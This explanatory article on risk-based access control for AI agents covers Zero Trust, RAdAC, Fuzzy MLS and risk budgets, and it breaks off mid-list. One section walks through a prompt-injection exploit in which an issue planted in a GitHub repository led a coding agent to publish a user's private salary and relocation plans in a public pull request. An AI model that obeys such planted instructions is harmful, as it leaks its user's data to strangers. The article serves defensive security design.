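# Adaptive, risk-based access control for autonomous AI agents

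## Why autonomous agents and Zero Trust pull against each other

Adaptive, risk-based access control widens or narrows permissions according to the estimated risk of an action. Researchers developed it for human users in the 2000s, partly to control access to classified documents, and have since begun adapting it to AI agents. An agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools to complete a task. Agents need permissions that change as they work, because nobody can list every step in advance. Zero Trust, a security doctrine that US federal agencies have spent years putting into practice, gives each actor as little access as possible and checks every request against policy. Adaptive access control tries to meet both demands.

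### Agents, permissions and privilege

The user gives an agent a task in ordinary language, and the agent's model calls tools in a loop until it has finished (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, 2025). An agent asked to find recent emails about an event and save a summary might search the mailbox, open several messages and write a text file. Each request to use a tool is a tool call.

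An agent's tool call succeeds only if the agent has permission for it. Saltzer and Schroeder defined a permission in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading or writing. They also stated the principle of least privilege, that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was to limit damage, since a program or user that makes an error can affect only what its permissions allow.

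*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) distinguishes a grant, which is a decision that confers permissions, from an agent's effective authority. Effective authority is everything the agent can cause to happen, including through credentials that its tools hold. An agent with a read-only account still has the authority to write if one of its tools logs in with an account that has write access.

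Standing privilege is permission that stays in force whether or not anyone is using it, and it builds up easily. According to Microsoft's Zero Trust documentation for AI, a disabled agent identity keeps its roles and group memberships. If someone re-enables it, they all take effect again without new approval.

### How Zero Trust handles a request

Older network security worked like a castle wall. Once past the firewall, a user or an intruder could reach a broad range of systems, and attackers who got in moved freely from one machine to the next. Zero Trust, a term that John Kindervag coined at the research company Forrester, drops the assumption that anything inside the wall is safe. The standard account comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, defined the aim as "accurate, least privilege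 per-request access decisions" on a network that defenders treat as already compromised. They gave seven principles:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect.
2. The organisation secures all communication, wherever on the network it starts.
3. It grants access to one resource at a time, for one session, with the least privilege the task needs.
4. A dynamic policy decides on access, using the current state of the requester's identity, software and device, and sometimes behaviour and surroundings.
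5. The organisation monitors the security of every device it owns or works with.
6. It verifies and authorises requesters before access begins, and keeps re-evaluating them afterwards.
7. It collects as much information as it can about its systems and uses it to improve the policy.

Rose and colleagues present these Zero Trust principles as an ideal that an organisation may not fully meet. They compare the problem to an airport where everyone past the security checkpoint mingles in the departure area and is trusted equally. Zero Trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each gate, which shrinks the area of shared trust.

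Suppose an employee's laptop requests access to the human resources database. Software on the laptop sends the request to the policy decision point, which consists of a policy engine and a policy administrator. The policy engine decides whether to grant access, using a procedure that Rose and colleagues call the trust algorithm, and records the decision. If access is granted, the policy administrator issues a credential for the session and instructs the policy enforcement point, here a gateway in front of the database, to open a connection. The gateway monitors the connection and closes it when the work ends, the session times out or the policy administrator withdraws approval. Messages about permission travel on a separate channel from the data, which keeps the requester away from the components that decide on access.

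An agent's requests are tool calls, so an obvious place for the gateway is between the agent and its tools. This works when a tool call has a clear meaning, such as "read this file", but works badly for agents that operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes, because a rule about clicks cannot distinguish opening a page from deleting an account. Christodorescu and colleagues point to one design that instead checks the messages the browser sends to the website, where the difference is visible.

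### What agents change

Zero Trust already calls for policies that respond to circumstances. Agents make it difficult to apply because the decision point must determine what a task requires in order to grant only that much access. This is fairly easy for a phone app, whose developer builds it for a fixed set of jobs, declares the permissions it needs, and leaves code that others can inspect. An agent has no such developer and no fixed program, only a request in ordinary language that can change at any time.

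Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate this with a browser agent working in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. A user asks the agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The policy should let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else. When the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and its working memory now contains text that other people wrote on the page. The system could wipe the memory and derive a new policy from the new request alone, which is safe but loses everything the agent has learned. Or it could keep the memory and derive the policy from context that may include hostile text. NIST had no settled answer in February 2026, when it asked industry in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how to establish least privilege for an agent whose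 necessary actions may be unpredictable at deployment.

Hostile text matters because it can carry prompt injections, which are hidden instructions that try to make the agent act against its user's wishes. Forbidding agents to take instructions from what they read would severely limit them. An agent learns how to use a tool from the tool's documentation, and an agent summarising one issue may discover that it depends on another and sensibly summarise both. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that such cases differ from attacks in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents cannot reliably establish where an instruction came from.

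An agent compromised by prompt injection also passes Zero Trust's identity checks, because it is the agent it claims to be and its credentials are valid. Rose and colleagues acknowledged the general weakness in 2020, noting that an attacker with valid credentials may still reach whatever the account is entitled to reach. They also warned that somebody might trick a software agent into acting on an attacker's behalf, though they meant the automated tools that administer security systems.

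When a person logs in, a decision point can go beyond the password by asking for a second factor such as a code on a phone, checking that the company manages the laptop, and noticing a login from an unusual country. According to Microsoft's product documentation, agents usually supply none of these signals. Microsoft's risk detection for agents relies mostly on behaviour, such as attempts to access unfamiliar resources, a surge in sign-ins, or repeated failed access attempts. The documentation gives no detection rates. There is also reason to expect trouble with general-purpose agents, because an agent that gets a new kind of task every day has less of a routine than a payroll clerk, which makes it harder to define what is unfamiliar.

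Agents can also act too fast for much of conventional security, which relies on noticing something odd and then stepping in. That works when an intruder needs hours, but an agent can read a confidential file and send it elsewhere in seconds. Even an automatic response doesn't stop an agent immediately because, as Parkinson and colleagues note, cancelling a credential takes time to propagate, and requests already under way go through.

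Some harm comes from a combination of requests that each look harmless. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) describes an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection looks low-risk on its own, but together they let the agent combine data and take actions that nobody approved as a whole. In an interview for Help Net Security's *Zero trust AI agents demand a different kind of security*, Chris Webber of the security company Teleport says that the actions of several agents can be destructive together even when each action is authorised. Webber sells a remedy for this problem, but his reasoning does not depend on that. A check on each request can detect these combinations only if it keeps a record of earlier requests.

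### The GitHub assistant

Parkinson and colleagues' running example shows the difficulty on a small scale. It is a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store code in repositories. The assistant reaches GitHub through a server built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to find and call tools. The user logs the assistant in with a classic access token, a kind of password for software, that covers every repository the user can open. The assistant can then use about 40 tools in all of those repositories, and 16 of the tools can make changes.

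An agent asked to summarize the open issues in one repository needs only two read-only tools, limited to that repository. An attacker can use any further access its token grants. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated how, using repositories made for the purpose. The researchers, who worked for a company selling agent security software, posted an issue in a public repository, as any stranger can. In it, they requested a section about the project's author, drawn from the author's other repositories. When the user told the agent to look at the open issues, it read the planted one, opened private repositories and published information from them, including the user's salary and plans to move to South America, in a public pull request.

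No tool malfunctioned, and the token's permissions allowed every step. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison calls this pattern the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them prevents this attack. The demonstration used only Claude 4 Opus, in May 2025, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work against later models.

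A token limited to reading that one repository would have stopped the leak. But the user's next task is to fix a failing build (the automated process that assembles and tests the code), which requires write access, and the task after that may involve another repository. With the narrow token, the assistant halts each time until somebody issues a new permission or approves a request. These interruptions delay the work and also weaken security, because people who want to get on with their work tend to approve broad extensions, and the narrow grant gradually becomes the broad one. With permissions fixed in advance, the user can therefore reduce exposure only by accepting more interruptions.

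### Two errors and three kinds of rule

Every access policy makes two kinds of mistake. It can block legitimate work, as when the assistant cannot push the repair it was asked to make, or permit harm, as when the assistant copies a private file into a public pull request. Tightening or loosening a limit reduces one error but increases the other. Reducing both requires better information about the request, because the same tool call, such as writing to a public repository, can be right in one session and a data breach in another. Rose and colleagues expected organisations to need a period of tuning, whose length depends on how many wrong denials and approvals they will tolerate. The two errors are seldom equally serious. A blocked repair delays somebody by a few minutes, but nobody can recall a salary figure once it is public.

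Policies differ in how much information they use. A static rule produces the same decision every time. For example, it might allow an agent to read repository A but never to delete anything. Such rules are easy to inspect, but they cannot distinguish a build repair from an attack that uses the same tools.

A context-dependent rule uses facts about the task or the session. One such rule, from Invariant Labs, limits an agent to a single repository per session. It would have stopped the assistant that had read the public issues from opening the private repositories, whatever instructions the planted text contained. The rule is as exact as a static one because the same history always produces the same decision. However, it also blocks a legitimate repair that involves two repositories.

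A risk-scored rule combines several signals into a number or level that estimates the danger, then uses it to choose a response. It might allow requests with low scores, refuse those with high scores, and refer the rest to a person. Microsoft's system assigns agents a risk level in this way, and an administrator can block those at the high level. Its documentation warns that unless a policy acts on the level, the system will record that an agent is probably compromised and still issue it credentials. Scoring can handle combinations of signals that nobody wrote a rule for, but somebody has to choose the signals, the weights and the cut-off, and an error in any of them may be hard to see.

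### Fixed limits or flexible ones

The argument for strict, fixed limits starts from the need for a guard to be reliable. Christodorescu and colleagues compare language models with the no-execute bit, a hardware setting that stops a processor from running data as if it were code. The bit works every time, so engineers can build other defences on it. A model that judges requests might refuse 99% of the unauthorised ones. That would be respectable against random accidents, but an attacker can search efficiently for harmless-looking inputs that fall in the remaining 1%. Engineers can also prove that some conventional components will always enforce a policy, but nobody can prove this for a model.

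This objection is strongest when a language model makes the decision. A score that a short program computes from recorded facts is as predictable as any rule. But some of those facts are estimates, such as whether a file is sensitive or a tool can send data out, and a wrong label produces a wrong score with no sign of the error. NIST favors predictability, and the ten design principles for agent identity it published in October 2026 include deterministic access decisions. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the principles separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try.

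The risk of irreversible harm strengthens the case for strict limits. An adaptive policy can restrict how much access an agent has and for how long, but a leak can happen in a moment. Parkinson and colleagues favour flexible permissions but accept that they aren't enough when misuse can't be undone. In those cases, they would either prohibit the access absolutely or require approval for each use.

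For an agent that only summarises issues, a permanent read-only grant is the right choice, and a risk score would add nothing. The case for flexible limits is stronger for a general-purpose assistant, because a permission set large enough for all its tasks is too large for nearly every one of them. Microsoft's security team describes how agents end up with too much access. A team gives an agent a broad read role because the job looks harmless. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and adds more write access than it intended instead of redesigning the role. Nobody revisits the role, so limits that were meant to be fixed loosen over time.

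Flexible permissions can also be tightened, which advocates of fixed limits tend to overlook. A policy that adapts during the session can withdraw the assistant's access to private repositories once it has read a stranger's text. At that point, the policy is stricter than any standing grant that lets the assistant do its job. Getting work done also requires accepting some risk. Rose and colleagues observe that an organisation could cut a resource off from the network and allow access only from a directly connected terminal, but that in most cases this would be disproportionate and could stop the work.

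Both positions can allow a few absolute prohibitions on the riskiest actions and free access to harmless ones. They differ on the actions in between, such as changing code on a branch that a colleague can restore, where a wrong refusal may do as much harm as a wrong approval. Flexibility is defensible for these actions to the extent that the decision point's information about what the task needs comes from sources an attacker cannot write to. These include the user's original request and a log of the permissions already granted, but not the agent's own explanation of why it needs more access, which may have come from an injected instruction.

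## Formal models: turning a risk score into an access decision

A risk-based policy needs a rule that turns a risk estimate into an access decision. Many of the ideas behind such rules come from US defence researchers who wanted officials to share secrets more freely without losing control of them. Their mathematics is easier to apply to AI agents than their assumptions about people are.

### The JASON panel's risk tokens

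In December 2004 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US Department of Defense, concluded that the rules protecting classified information had become too rigid to follow. According to The Washington Times (2004), users complained of outdated bureaucracy and a clearance process so slow that many serving soldiers could never get through it. Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004) quotes two of the panel's examples of people working around the rules. Staff gave documents too low a classification so they could carry them between meetings, and troops in Iraq treated Predator drone imagery as unclassified and protected it with improvised procedures.

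JASON argued that the system had no "knob" for trading security against operational needs. It proposed that the country first decide how many secret documents it could tolerate losing in a year. The number has to be above zero, since every operation carries some risk. Officials would then release information until the risk reached that limit, instead of keeping risk as low as possible.

JASON suggested using tokens to keep count of risk. One token stood for the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance view one document, on screen only, for one day. A paper copy is easier to leak, so it would require more tokens. In Parkinson and colleagues' summary, employees could receive new tokens each year, and anyone whose risk factor rose would need a manager's approval. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007) pointed out in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* that JASON had no mathematical model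 for working out the risk of an access or the value of a token.

### Risk-Adaptable Access Control and its override

McGraw of the US National Security Agency set out a full decision procedure in *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*. *Situational Awareness based Risk-Adapatable Access Control in Enterprise Networks* (2017) dates the proposal to 2009 and describes it as meant to improve on role-based and attribute-based control, neither of which takes risk into account. Role-based control grants permissions by job, and attribute-based control compares facts about the person and the document.

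McGraw's complaint was that older systems treat refusal as the safe choice, although withholding information can do more damage than leaking it. RAdAC therefore weighs security risk against operational need, meaning how far the success of a mission depends on sharing the information. Traditional systems also had a "need to know" test, but it could only restrict access. In RAdAC, need can open a door that risk would have closed. The procedure has seven steps:

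1. The system estimates the risk from the people involved, their computers and their surroundings, and combines these into an overall figure.
2. It compares the separate risks and the overall figure with the levels that the policy accepts for the document.
3. If the risks are acceptable, the system checks whether the policy also demands proof of operational need. If not, it grants access at once.
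4. If a risk is too high, the system checks whether the policy lets operational need override that kind of risk in the present situation. If not, it refuses.
5. Where need matters, the system assesses it from facts such as rank, location or membership of a team, or asks a supervisor to vouch for it.
6. It grants access if the need meets the policy's standard, and refuses otherwise.
7. It records the decision and the reasons for it, and uses them to improve later decisions.

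A request goes through step 3 or step 4, never both. Suppose soldiers under fire ask for a classified map on an ordinary laptop, and one of them has no clearance. Both that soldier and the laptop pose too much risk. If the policy for combat allows an override for both, and a commander vouches for the need, the soldiers get the map. If the policy allows an override for weak devices but not for uncleared people, the request fails at step 4 without anyone assessing the need.

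The policy may let need outweigh any risk, however severe. RAdAC therefore has a ceiling only if someone writes into the policy for step 4 a rule that no score or approval can override. An agent would also make step 5 harder, because its stated need may come from an injected instruction.

McGraw left the risk calculation open, suggesting only that Bayesian probability or fuzzy set theory might help. In 2011 Kandala, Sandhu and Bhamidipati, in *An Attribute Based Framework for Risk-Adaptive Access Control Models*, observed that RAdAC still lacked a precise formal model and wrote one. In their sample policy, a user may read a document if the user's clearance is high enough, national alert levels are within set limits and the risk is at most a threshold, x1. They deliberately did not specify how to compute that risk. In their model, each fact about a request carries a record of who supplied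 it and how much assurance that supplier gives. They limited users to humans "for simplicity", but noted that the concept could extend to autonomous agents.

### Fuzzy Multi-Level Security

Cheng and colleagues, who worked at IBM and the US Department of Defense, supplied the missing arithmetic. They started from multi-level security, the traditional scheme for classified documents. It lets a person read a document only if the person's clearance is at least as high as the document's sensitivity and the person belongs to every category, such as a particular project, that the document carries. Their version, Fuzzy MLS, keeps the levels and categories but replaces the yes-or-no test with a quantity:

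risk = probability of unauthorised disclosure × damage from disclosure

Classification levels roughly correspond to orders of magnitude of loss, so the model sets the damage at a^ol, where ol is the sensitivity level of the document (the "object") and a is a constant. With a = 10, each additional level multiplies the damage by ten.

The probability is harder to estimate because it depends on what a person will do. Cheng and colleagues reasoned that people can still compare cases. Most would agree, for example, that a top-secret file is more likely to leak from somebody without clearance than from somebody with it. A formula can turn consistent comparisons into a risk index, a number that ranks accesses by how likely misuse seems. A second formula converts the index into a probability, and it only has to give a higher probability for a higher index. Administrators can therefore adjust the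 probabilities as they learn more, without changing the ranking.

### A worked case

The most developed index in Fuzzy MLS is the temptation index, TI, which ranks how tempting it would be for a reader to leak a document on purpose:

TI = a^(ol − sl) / (m − ol)

Here sl is the clearance level of the reader (the "subject"), ol is the sensitivity level of the document (the "object"), and m is a number above the highest sensitivity level the system handles. Temptation rises with the document's sensitivity and falls with the reader's clearance. It never reaches zero, because Cheng and colleagues held that nobody is completely trustworthy. Dividing by m − ol makes the index higher for more sensitive documents even when the gap between sensitivity and clearance stays the same. As ol approaches m, the index goes to infinity, and a person should decide instead of a machine.

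An S-shaped curve converts the index into P1, the probability of a deliberate leak:

P1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(TI − mid)))

The constant mid is the index at which the probability is one half, and k sets how steep the curve is. Cheng and colleagues' example uses a = 10, m = 11, k = 1 and mid = 3. For a reader with clearance 6 who requests a document of sensitivity 7, the index is 10^1 / (11 − 7) = 2.5, and P1 is 1 / (1 + e^0.5), or about 0.378. The damage is 10^7 units, so the risk is about 3.8 million.

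Fuzzy MLS compares this figure with two limits. The system allows access outright if the figure is below the soft boundary and always refuses it if the figure is above the hard boundary. The table applies a soft boundary of 1 million and a hard boundary of 8 million, both chosen here for illustration, to three readers of the same document.

| Reader's clearance | TI | P1 | Risk | Traditional rule | Fuzzy MLS |
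|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.060 | 0.6 million | Allow | Allow |
| 6 | 2.5 | 0.378 | 3.8 million | Refuse | Allow with safeguards |
| 5 | 25 | almost 1 | 10 million | Refuse | Refuse |

These figures assume that the reader fully needs the information in the document's category. Otherwise the model also includes P2, a probability that covers accidental disclosure, such as a slip of the tongue. Each reader has a degree of membership in each category, from 0 to 1, that reflects how much the reader needs its information. The organisation accepts more of the chance of accidental disclosure from people with a strong need, and P2 is the part it does not accept. If a document belongs to several categories, the model uses the largest P2. The two probabilities combine as P1 + P2 − P1 × P2. With a P2 of 0.1, the reader with clearance 6 has a total probability of about 0.44 and a risk of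 4.4 million.

### Safeguards and risk credit

Between the two boundaries, the system grants access but takes steps to reduce the risk. Nobody can make a reader more trustworthy on the spot, so Cheng and colleagues proposed measures that make a leak less likely or less harmful. Detailed logs and compulsory reviews deter people from misusing what they read. Running the reader's software in a sandbox, an isolated environment, helps prevent accidental leaks. Slowing the flow of information, or restricting what the reader may open next, limits the damage. Most of these measures would work for an agent, although deterrence would probably work least well because an agent has no career to protect.

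The system can also give each user a line of risk credit and deduct the difference between the risk of an access and the soft boundary. In the example, the reader with clearance 6 would use about 2.8 million units. Managers periodically compare the results a user delivered with the risk credit the user used, and raise or lower the credit. Cheng and colleagues also sketched a market in which employees could sell coworkers the risk units they had no good use for. Later researchers have adapted the idea into risk budgets for agents.

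Cheng and colleagues wrote that the organisation's total risk would always stay below the sum of all credit lines. That doesn't follow if only the excess risk is deducted from users' credit. The reader with clearance 7 uses no credit, yet ten such reads add 6 million units of expected damage. An agent that makes thousands of tool calls, each using little credit, would add uncounted risk in the same way without trying to. The prototype avoided the problem by deducting the whole risk of a request from the user's budget.

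IBM built that prototype into System S, an experimental system for analysing large streams of data. A user asked a question and stated the most risk they would accept for an answer. The planning software proposed several ways to answer within that limit, each with its own risk, and the user chose one. This showed that the calculation can run inside a working system, but Cheng and colleagues reported no measurements of leaks prevented or work completed.

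System S applied Fuzzy MLS only when a person read a result. Untrusted programs were held to fixed rules that stopped them from reading above their level or passing secrets to a lower one, because a faulty or malicious program could mislabel a secret and expose it. An AI agent is hard to place in this design. To do its job, it needs the flexibility that the design gives people, but it is a program, and a stranger's text can redirect it.

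### The trust algorithm in Zero Trust

The policy engine in a Zero Trust system must also turn a risk score into an access decision. Rose and colleagues describe the options for its trust algorithm but give no formula. The algorithm uses the request, records about the requester, the condition of the device, the resource's requirements and outside reports on current threats. Either the organisation or the vendor sets the weight of each source.

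A criteria-based algorithm grants access only if the request passes every test on a list. A score-based algorithm adds weighted values to get a confidence level and compares it with the threshold for that resource. Unlike a risk score, a higher confidence level favors access. If the level is below the threshold, the engine can refuse access or grant less, such as permission to read a file but not change it.

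Adding up scores lets a strong signal make up for a weak one. Suppose identity counts for 50% of the score, the device for 30% and behaviour for 20%, and access requires 0.8. An agent compromised by prompt injection can still get full marks for identity and device. If its behaviour scores 0.2, the total is 0.84 and the request goes through. A separate minimum for behaviour, set above 0.2, would block the request.

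Rose and colleagues also distinguish algorithms that judge each request alone from those that consider the requester's recent history. In their example, a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day suddenly opens more than 100. An algorithm with access to the history can raise an alert, while one that judges each request alone may find nothing wrong. They recommend using history where possible, although this is slower and requires the policy engine to keep records on every requester and receive reports from the enforcement points.

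### When to allow, ask or deny

None of these models derives its boundaries. The simple calculation below uses made-up numbers to show what those boundaries depend on. "Asking" means escalating to a human reviewer.

Let an action be worth V if it is legitimate and cost L if it is harmful, and let p be the probability that it is harmful. A review costs c, and the reviewer catches a harmful action with probability d. Assume that the reviewer never blocks a legitimate one. The expected results are:

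- Allow: (1 − p)V − pL
- Ask: (1 − p)V − p(1 − d)L − c
- Deny: 0

Compared with allowing, asking prevents an expected loss of pdL but costs c, so it is better when p exceeds c/(dL). Denying is better than asking when the expected result of asking is negative, which happens when p exceeds (V − c)/(V + (1 − d)L).

With V = 1, L = 200, c = 0.2 and d = 0.8, the policy should allow the action if the probability of harm is below 0.125%, ask if it is between 0.125% and about 1.95%, and deny above that. At a probability of 1%, allowing the action loses 1.01 units on average, while asking gains 0.39. The policy should deny even an action that is 98% likely to be legitimate, because the harm is 200 times as large as the benefit.

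These two limits are a soft and a hard boundary. Multiplying the soft boundary by L gives an expected loss of c/d, here 0.25 units, however large L is. This supports Cheng and colleagues' choice to draw boundaries on a scale of risk instead of probability. The value of the action, V, doesn't affect the soft boundary, but it strongly affects the hard one. If V rises from 1 to 10, the policy should keep asking until the probability of harm reaches 19.6%. McGraw's override has the same effect, since an urgent need justifies considering a request that the system would otherwise refuse outright.

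If the reviewer's detection rate d falls to 0.1, asking beats allowing only when the risk is above 1%, but denying already beats asking above 0.44%. Asking is then never the best choice, and the policy should switch straight from allowing to denying at about 0.5%. With the other numbers unchanged, a reviewer has to catch slightly more than 20% of harmful actions for asking to be worthwhile. Whether real reviewers catch that many can only be determined by measuring their performance. Reviewers who also reject legitimate work would further narrow the range of risk in which asking is the best choice.

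### Are the probabilities only guesses?

Nobody knows the true probability that a given request will cause harm. Cheng and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that every access policy is a guess. They showed that the traditional rule can be written in their notation, with the probability of a deliberate leak set to 0 if the reader's clearance is high enough and 1 if it isn't. Both numbers are wrong, and Cheng and colleagues noted that most leaks of classified information come from people with high clearances. People can at least inspect and correct an explicit estimate.

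The reply shows that guessing is unavoidable, but not that a more detailed guess leads to better decisions. In Fuzzy MLS's own example settings, with k = 1, the probability of a deliberate leak never falls below about 4.7%, even for the most trusted reader. A reader with clearance 10 who opens a level-7 document then carries a risk of about 470,000 units, while a reader with clearance 1 who opens a level-5 document carries only 100,000. Any soft boundary that lets the first reader work freely would also admit the second, whose clearance is four levels too low. Setting k to 3 cuts the first reader's risk to about 1,200, below the second reader's. Both settings meet the requirement that a higher index give a higher probability.

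Choosing a formula is a policy decision, because formulas can disagree even on which of two requests is riskier. In 2013 Khambhammettu, Boulares and colleagues compared two such requests in *A Framework for Risk Assessment in Access Control Systems*. Alice, with a trust score of 90, wants the launch codes for nuclear weapons, which have a sensitivity of 100. Bob, with a trust score of 80, wants the weapons' location, which has a sensitivity of 90. Alice's request is the greater threat if sensitivity comes first, and Bob's is if trust comes first. They suggest putting sensitivity first for an organisation's own staff and trust first for outsiders. The temptation index would rank Alice's request higher, since the gap between sensitivity and trust is the same for both requests and the launch codes are more sensitive.

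The labels that go into the formula are uncertain too. In *Risk Based Access Control with Uncertain and Time-Dependent Sensitivity* (2010), Clark, Tapiador and colleagues proposed replacing each fixed label with a set of possible levels, each with a probability. Both can change over time. For example, the target of an air strike is far more sensitive an hour before the attack than an hour after it. Suppose each level means ten times the damage of the one below, and a document has a 90% chance of belonging at level 5 and a 10% chance of belonging at level 7. Its expected damage is almost 11 times that of a document known to be at level 5, so a system that uses only the most likely label would miss about 90% of the expected damage.

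Rough risk estimates can still be good enough. In the threshold example, the system asks when the probability is between 0.125% and 1.95%, so an estimate of 0.5% can be almost four times too high or too low without changing the decision. Underestimating the risk can also be worse than overestimating it. If the true probability is 0.1% and the system estimates 1%, it asks unnecessarily and loses 0.04 units. If the true probability is 1% and the system estimates 0.1%, it allows the action and loses 1.40 units compared with asking. Rounding risk upwards therefore makes sense as long as reviewers are good. These margins offer less protection against an attacker who searches for errors in the score.

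### One number for different harms

A single score can also hide what kind of harm is at stake. A 1% chance of losing 100 units and a 0.001% chance of losing 100,000 both have an expected loss of 1, but an organisation might easily absorb the smaller loss and not survive the larger one. As a partial remedy, Cheng and colleagues suggested considering the variance of the loss as well as its expected value. The variance, which measures how widely outcomes spread around the average, is about 99 in the first case and about 100,000 in the second.

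Variance still doesn't show whether the risk is a leaked salary or a deleted database. Fuzzy MLS measures only the risk that somebody discloses what they read, so its formulas don't cover a request to delete a file. Khambhammettu and colleagues estimate how an action would affect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, but they too produce one score per request. RAdAC handles this better because it keeps separate risk figures for people, devices and surroundings alongside the overall one, and the policy can set a limit for each.

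The same approach would suit an agent's tool calls. A policy could set separate limits for the risks of disclosure and destruction, and refuse a request that exceeds either. With a single combined score, a very low chance of a leak could offset a high chance of irreversible deletion. However, somebody would have to set and maintain more limits.

### Why adoption for people stayed limited

McGraw did not expect full implementation before 2016 and listed many obstacles. The system would need data on the trustworthiness of people who had never had a background check, and on the security of every computer they might use. Someone would have to translate policymakers' intentions into machine-readable rules and resolve conflicts between rules from different agencies and governments. The software would have to be provably correct and respond almost instantly. McGraw also imagined an official protesting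 that it is illegal to give classified information to people without clearance, and called culture a difficult barrier.

Institutions had little reason to overcome these obstacles. Secrecy News remarked that JASON had ignored how classification serves agencies' political and bureaucratic interests. J. William Leonard, who then oversaw the government's secrecy rules, broadly agreed with JASON but told The Washington Times that the battlefield was very different from Washington offices. He added that agencies had already gained more freedom to share secrets in emergencies. More than a decade later, the Federation of American Scientists' *risk avoidance* (2017) described persistent dissatisfaction within the security bureaucracy over secrecy policy. It warned that risk management without illustrative guidance would remain "in the eye of the beholder".

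Users would also have faced extra work. Parkinson and colleagues note that researchers who designed a budget-based system worried about the burden of deciding when to spend, and that JASON itself wanted tokens to cause as little disruption as possible. A credit line helps people who occasionally need an unusual document, but people who have to decide whether each file is worth the tokens may prefer the old rules.

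Risk scores did spread in a narrower role, checking log-ins. *Frictionless Authentication Systems* (2018) reported that companies such as RSA and ForgeRock sold identity products that assessed requests using the user's device, location and time of day. It criticised many of these products for relying on weighted scores or "meaningless user-defined risk thresholds". Log-ins are easier to assess than requests for classified documents because the system mainly has to judge whether the person owns the account, and it can easily ask for a code from their phone. It doesn't have to quantify the risk of what the person reads afterwards, a problem JASON left unsolved.

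## Models and simulations of risk budgets

A policy that scores each request separately misses harm that builds up over many requests. Suppose a hospital expects to lose 2 units per leaked patient record, and its policy allows any query that puts fewer than 25 units at risk. A query that returns ten records passes because it risks at most 20 units. A thousand such queries also pass, although together they risk up to 20,000, and the same is true if a thousand agents make one query each. Lowering the cut-off doesn't help, because any cut-off low enough to block the thousandth query would also block the first.

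A risk budget limits the total risk taken during a task or a period. The system deducts an amount for each action and refuses or escalates actions once the budget runs out. Risk credit in Fuzzy MLS did this for people, and two proposals from 2026 do it for agents. Both proposals are supported only by short proofs about the bookkeeping and simulations with invented numbers. They also rely on assumptions about labels and the amounts to deduct, which neither proposal has tested in a working system.

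### Risk markets and budgets for people

Traditional multi-level security fixes what each person may read but doesn't limit the total risk. *Trading in Risk* (Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi, 2007) keeps JASON's limit on total risk, counted in tokens, and lets employees trade the tokens. An employee who wants a document gets a price in tokens and can pay it, choose a less risky form of access, or bid for more tokens in an auction. Wages depend partly on trading results, which gives employees a reason to spend tokens only when the work justifies the risk.

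Molloy and colleagues had no real data on leaks, so they tested the market in a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with randomly drawn inputs. Simulated employees worked through queues of documents, each with a benefit and a possible damage. The auction used about 92–95% of the risk an ideal auction would have allocated. Handing out tokens in advance used only about 15% of the risk limit, because many people had too few tokens to buy anything and others had tokens to spare. Multi-level security produced more benefit than the market but far more harm, and its results varied more. A hard limit on each request prevented the market's worst losses, so such a limit is useful even when the total is also limited.

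Molloy and colleagues assumed that employees are rational and selfish. An agent has no wage to protect, so a market for agents would have to give them some other reason to economise. They also argued that a cap on tokens bounds the damage even if the risk estimates are inaccurate. However, the cap limits only the number of tokens spent, so if every price is half what it should be, the same tokens allow twice the expected harm.

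*Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) puts a price on every permission, including those a person's role already covers. The model was designed with hospitals in mind, where staff often need access to records that administrators did not anticipate. The paper cites a study of eight Norwegian hospitals in which 17% of record accesses used an override meant for exceptions, too many for anyone to monitor.

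In one risk-budget model, the price of a permission is based on the worst harm its misuse could cause, and is higher if the user gets it through a powerful role. Users can also buy permissions outside their roles at a multiple of the normal price. In one example, an intern with a weekly budget of 200 units pays 35 units for such a permission, five times the normal price of 7. Where one person must not combine two roles, such as requesting payments and approving them, the multiplier is infinite, so no budget is large enough to buy the permission.

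The budget itself depends on the expected work and on β, the estimated probability that the user is malicious:

budget = (1 − β) × sum over permissions of (expected uses × price)

A nurse who tries to copy the whole patient database runs out of budget partway through, as does an intruder using the nurse's password. Yemini, Dailianas and colleagues had sought a similar effect for computer networks in *MarketNet* (2000), which uses prices and budgets to limit how much an attacker can do.

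Salim and colleagues had not tested their model on users, so they didn't know whether people would avoid records they needed in order to save budget, or rush to use leftover units before they expired. According to *Optimal budget allocation in budget-based access control*, researchers had mostly studied how to add budgets to access control, not how large the budgets should be.

### Elastic least privilege

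In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues adapted these ideas to agents under the name elastic least privilege. Their scheme deducts from an agent's risk budget for every minute the agent holds a permission beyond its usual ones, even if it isn't using that permission, whereas earlier schemes mostly deduct for each access.

An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions that don't count against its risk budget. Its owner also sets an envelope, the largest set of permissions the agent may hold without a change of policy. The agent can request a lease on any permission in the envelope. A component called the issuer decides on each request, grants approved ones a credential that expires with the lease, and tracks the budget. The issuer runs outside the agent's model, so a prompt injection can change what the agent requests but not how the issuer decides.

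The organisation's security staff set the ceiling. It can forbid single actions, such as deleting a repository, but it can also forbid combinations. Parkinson and colleagues take their main example from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which allows an agent at most two of the following properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
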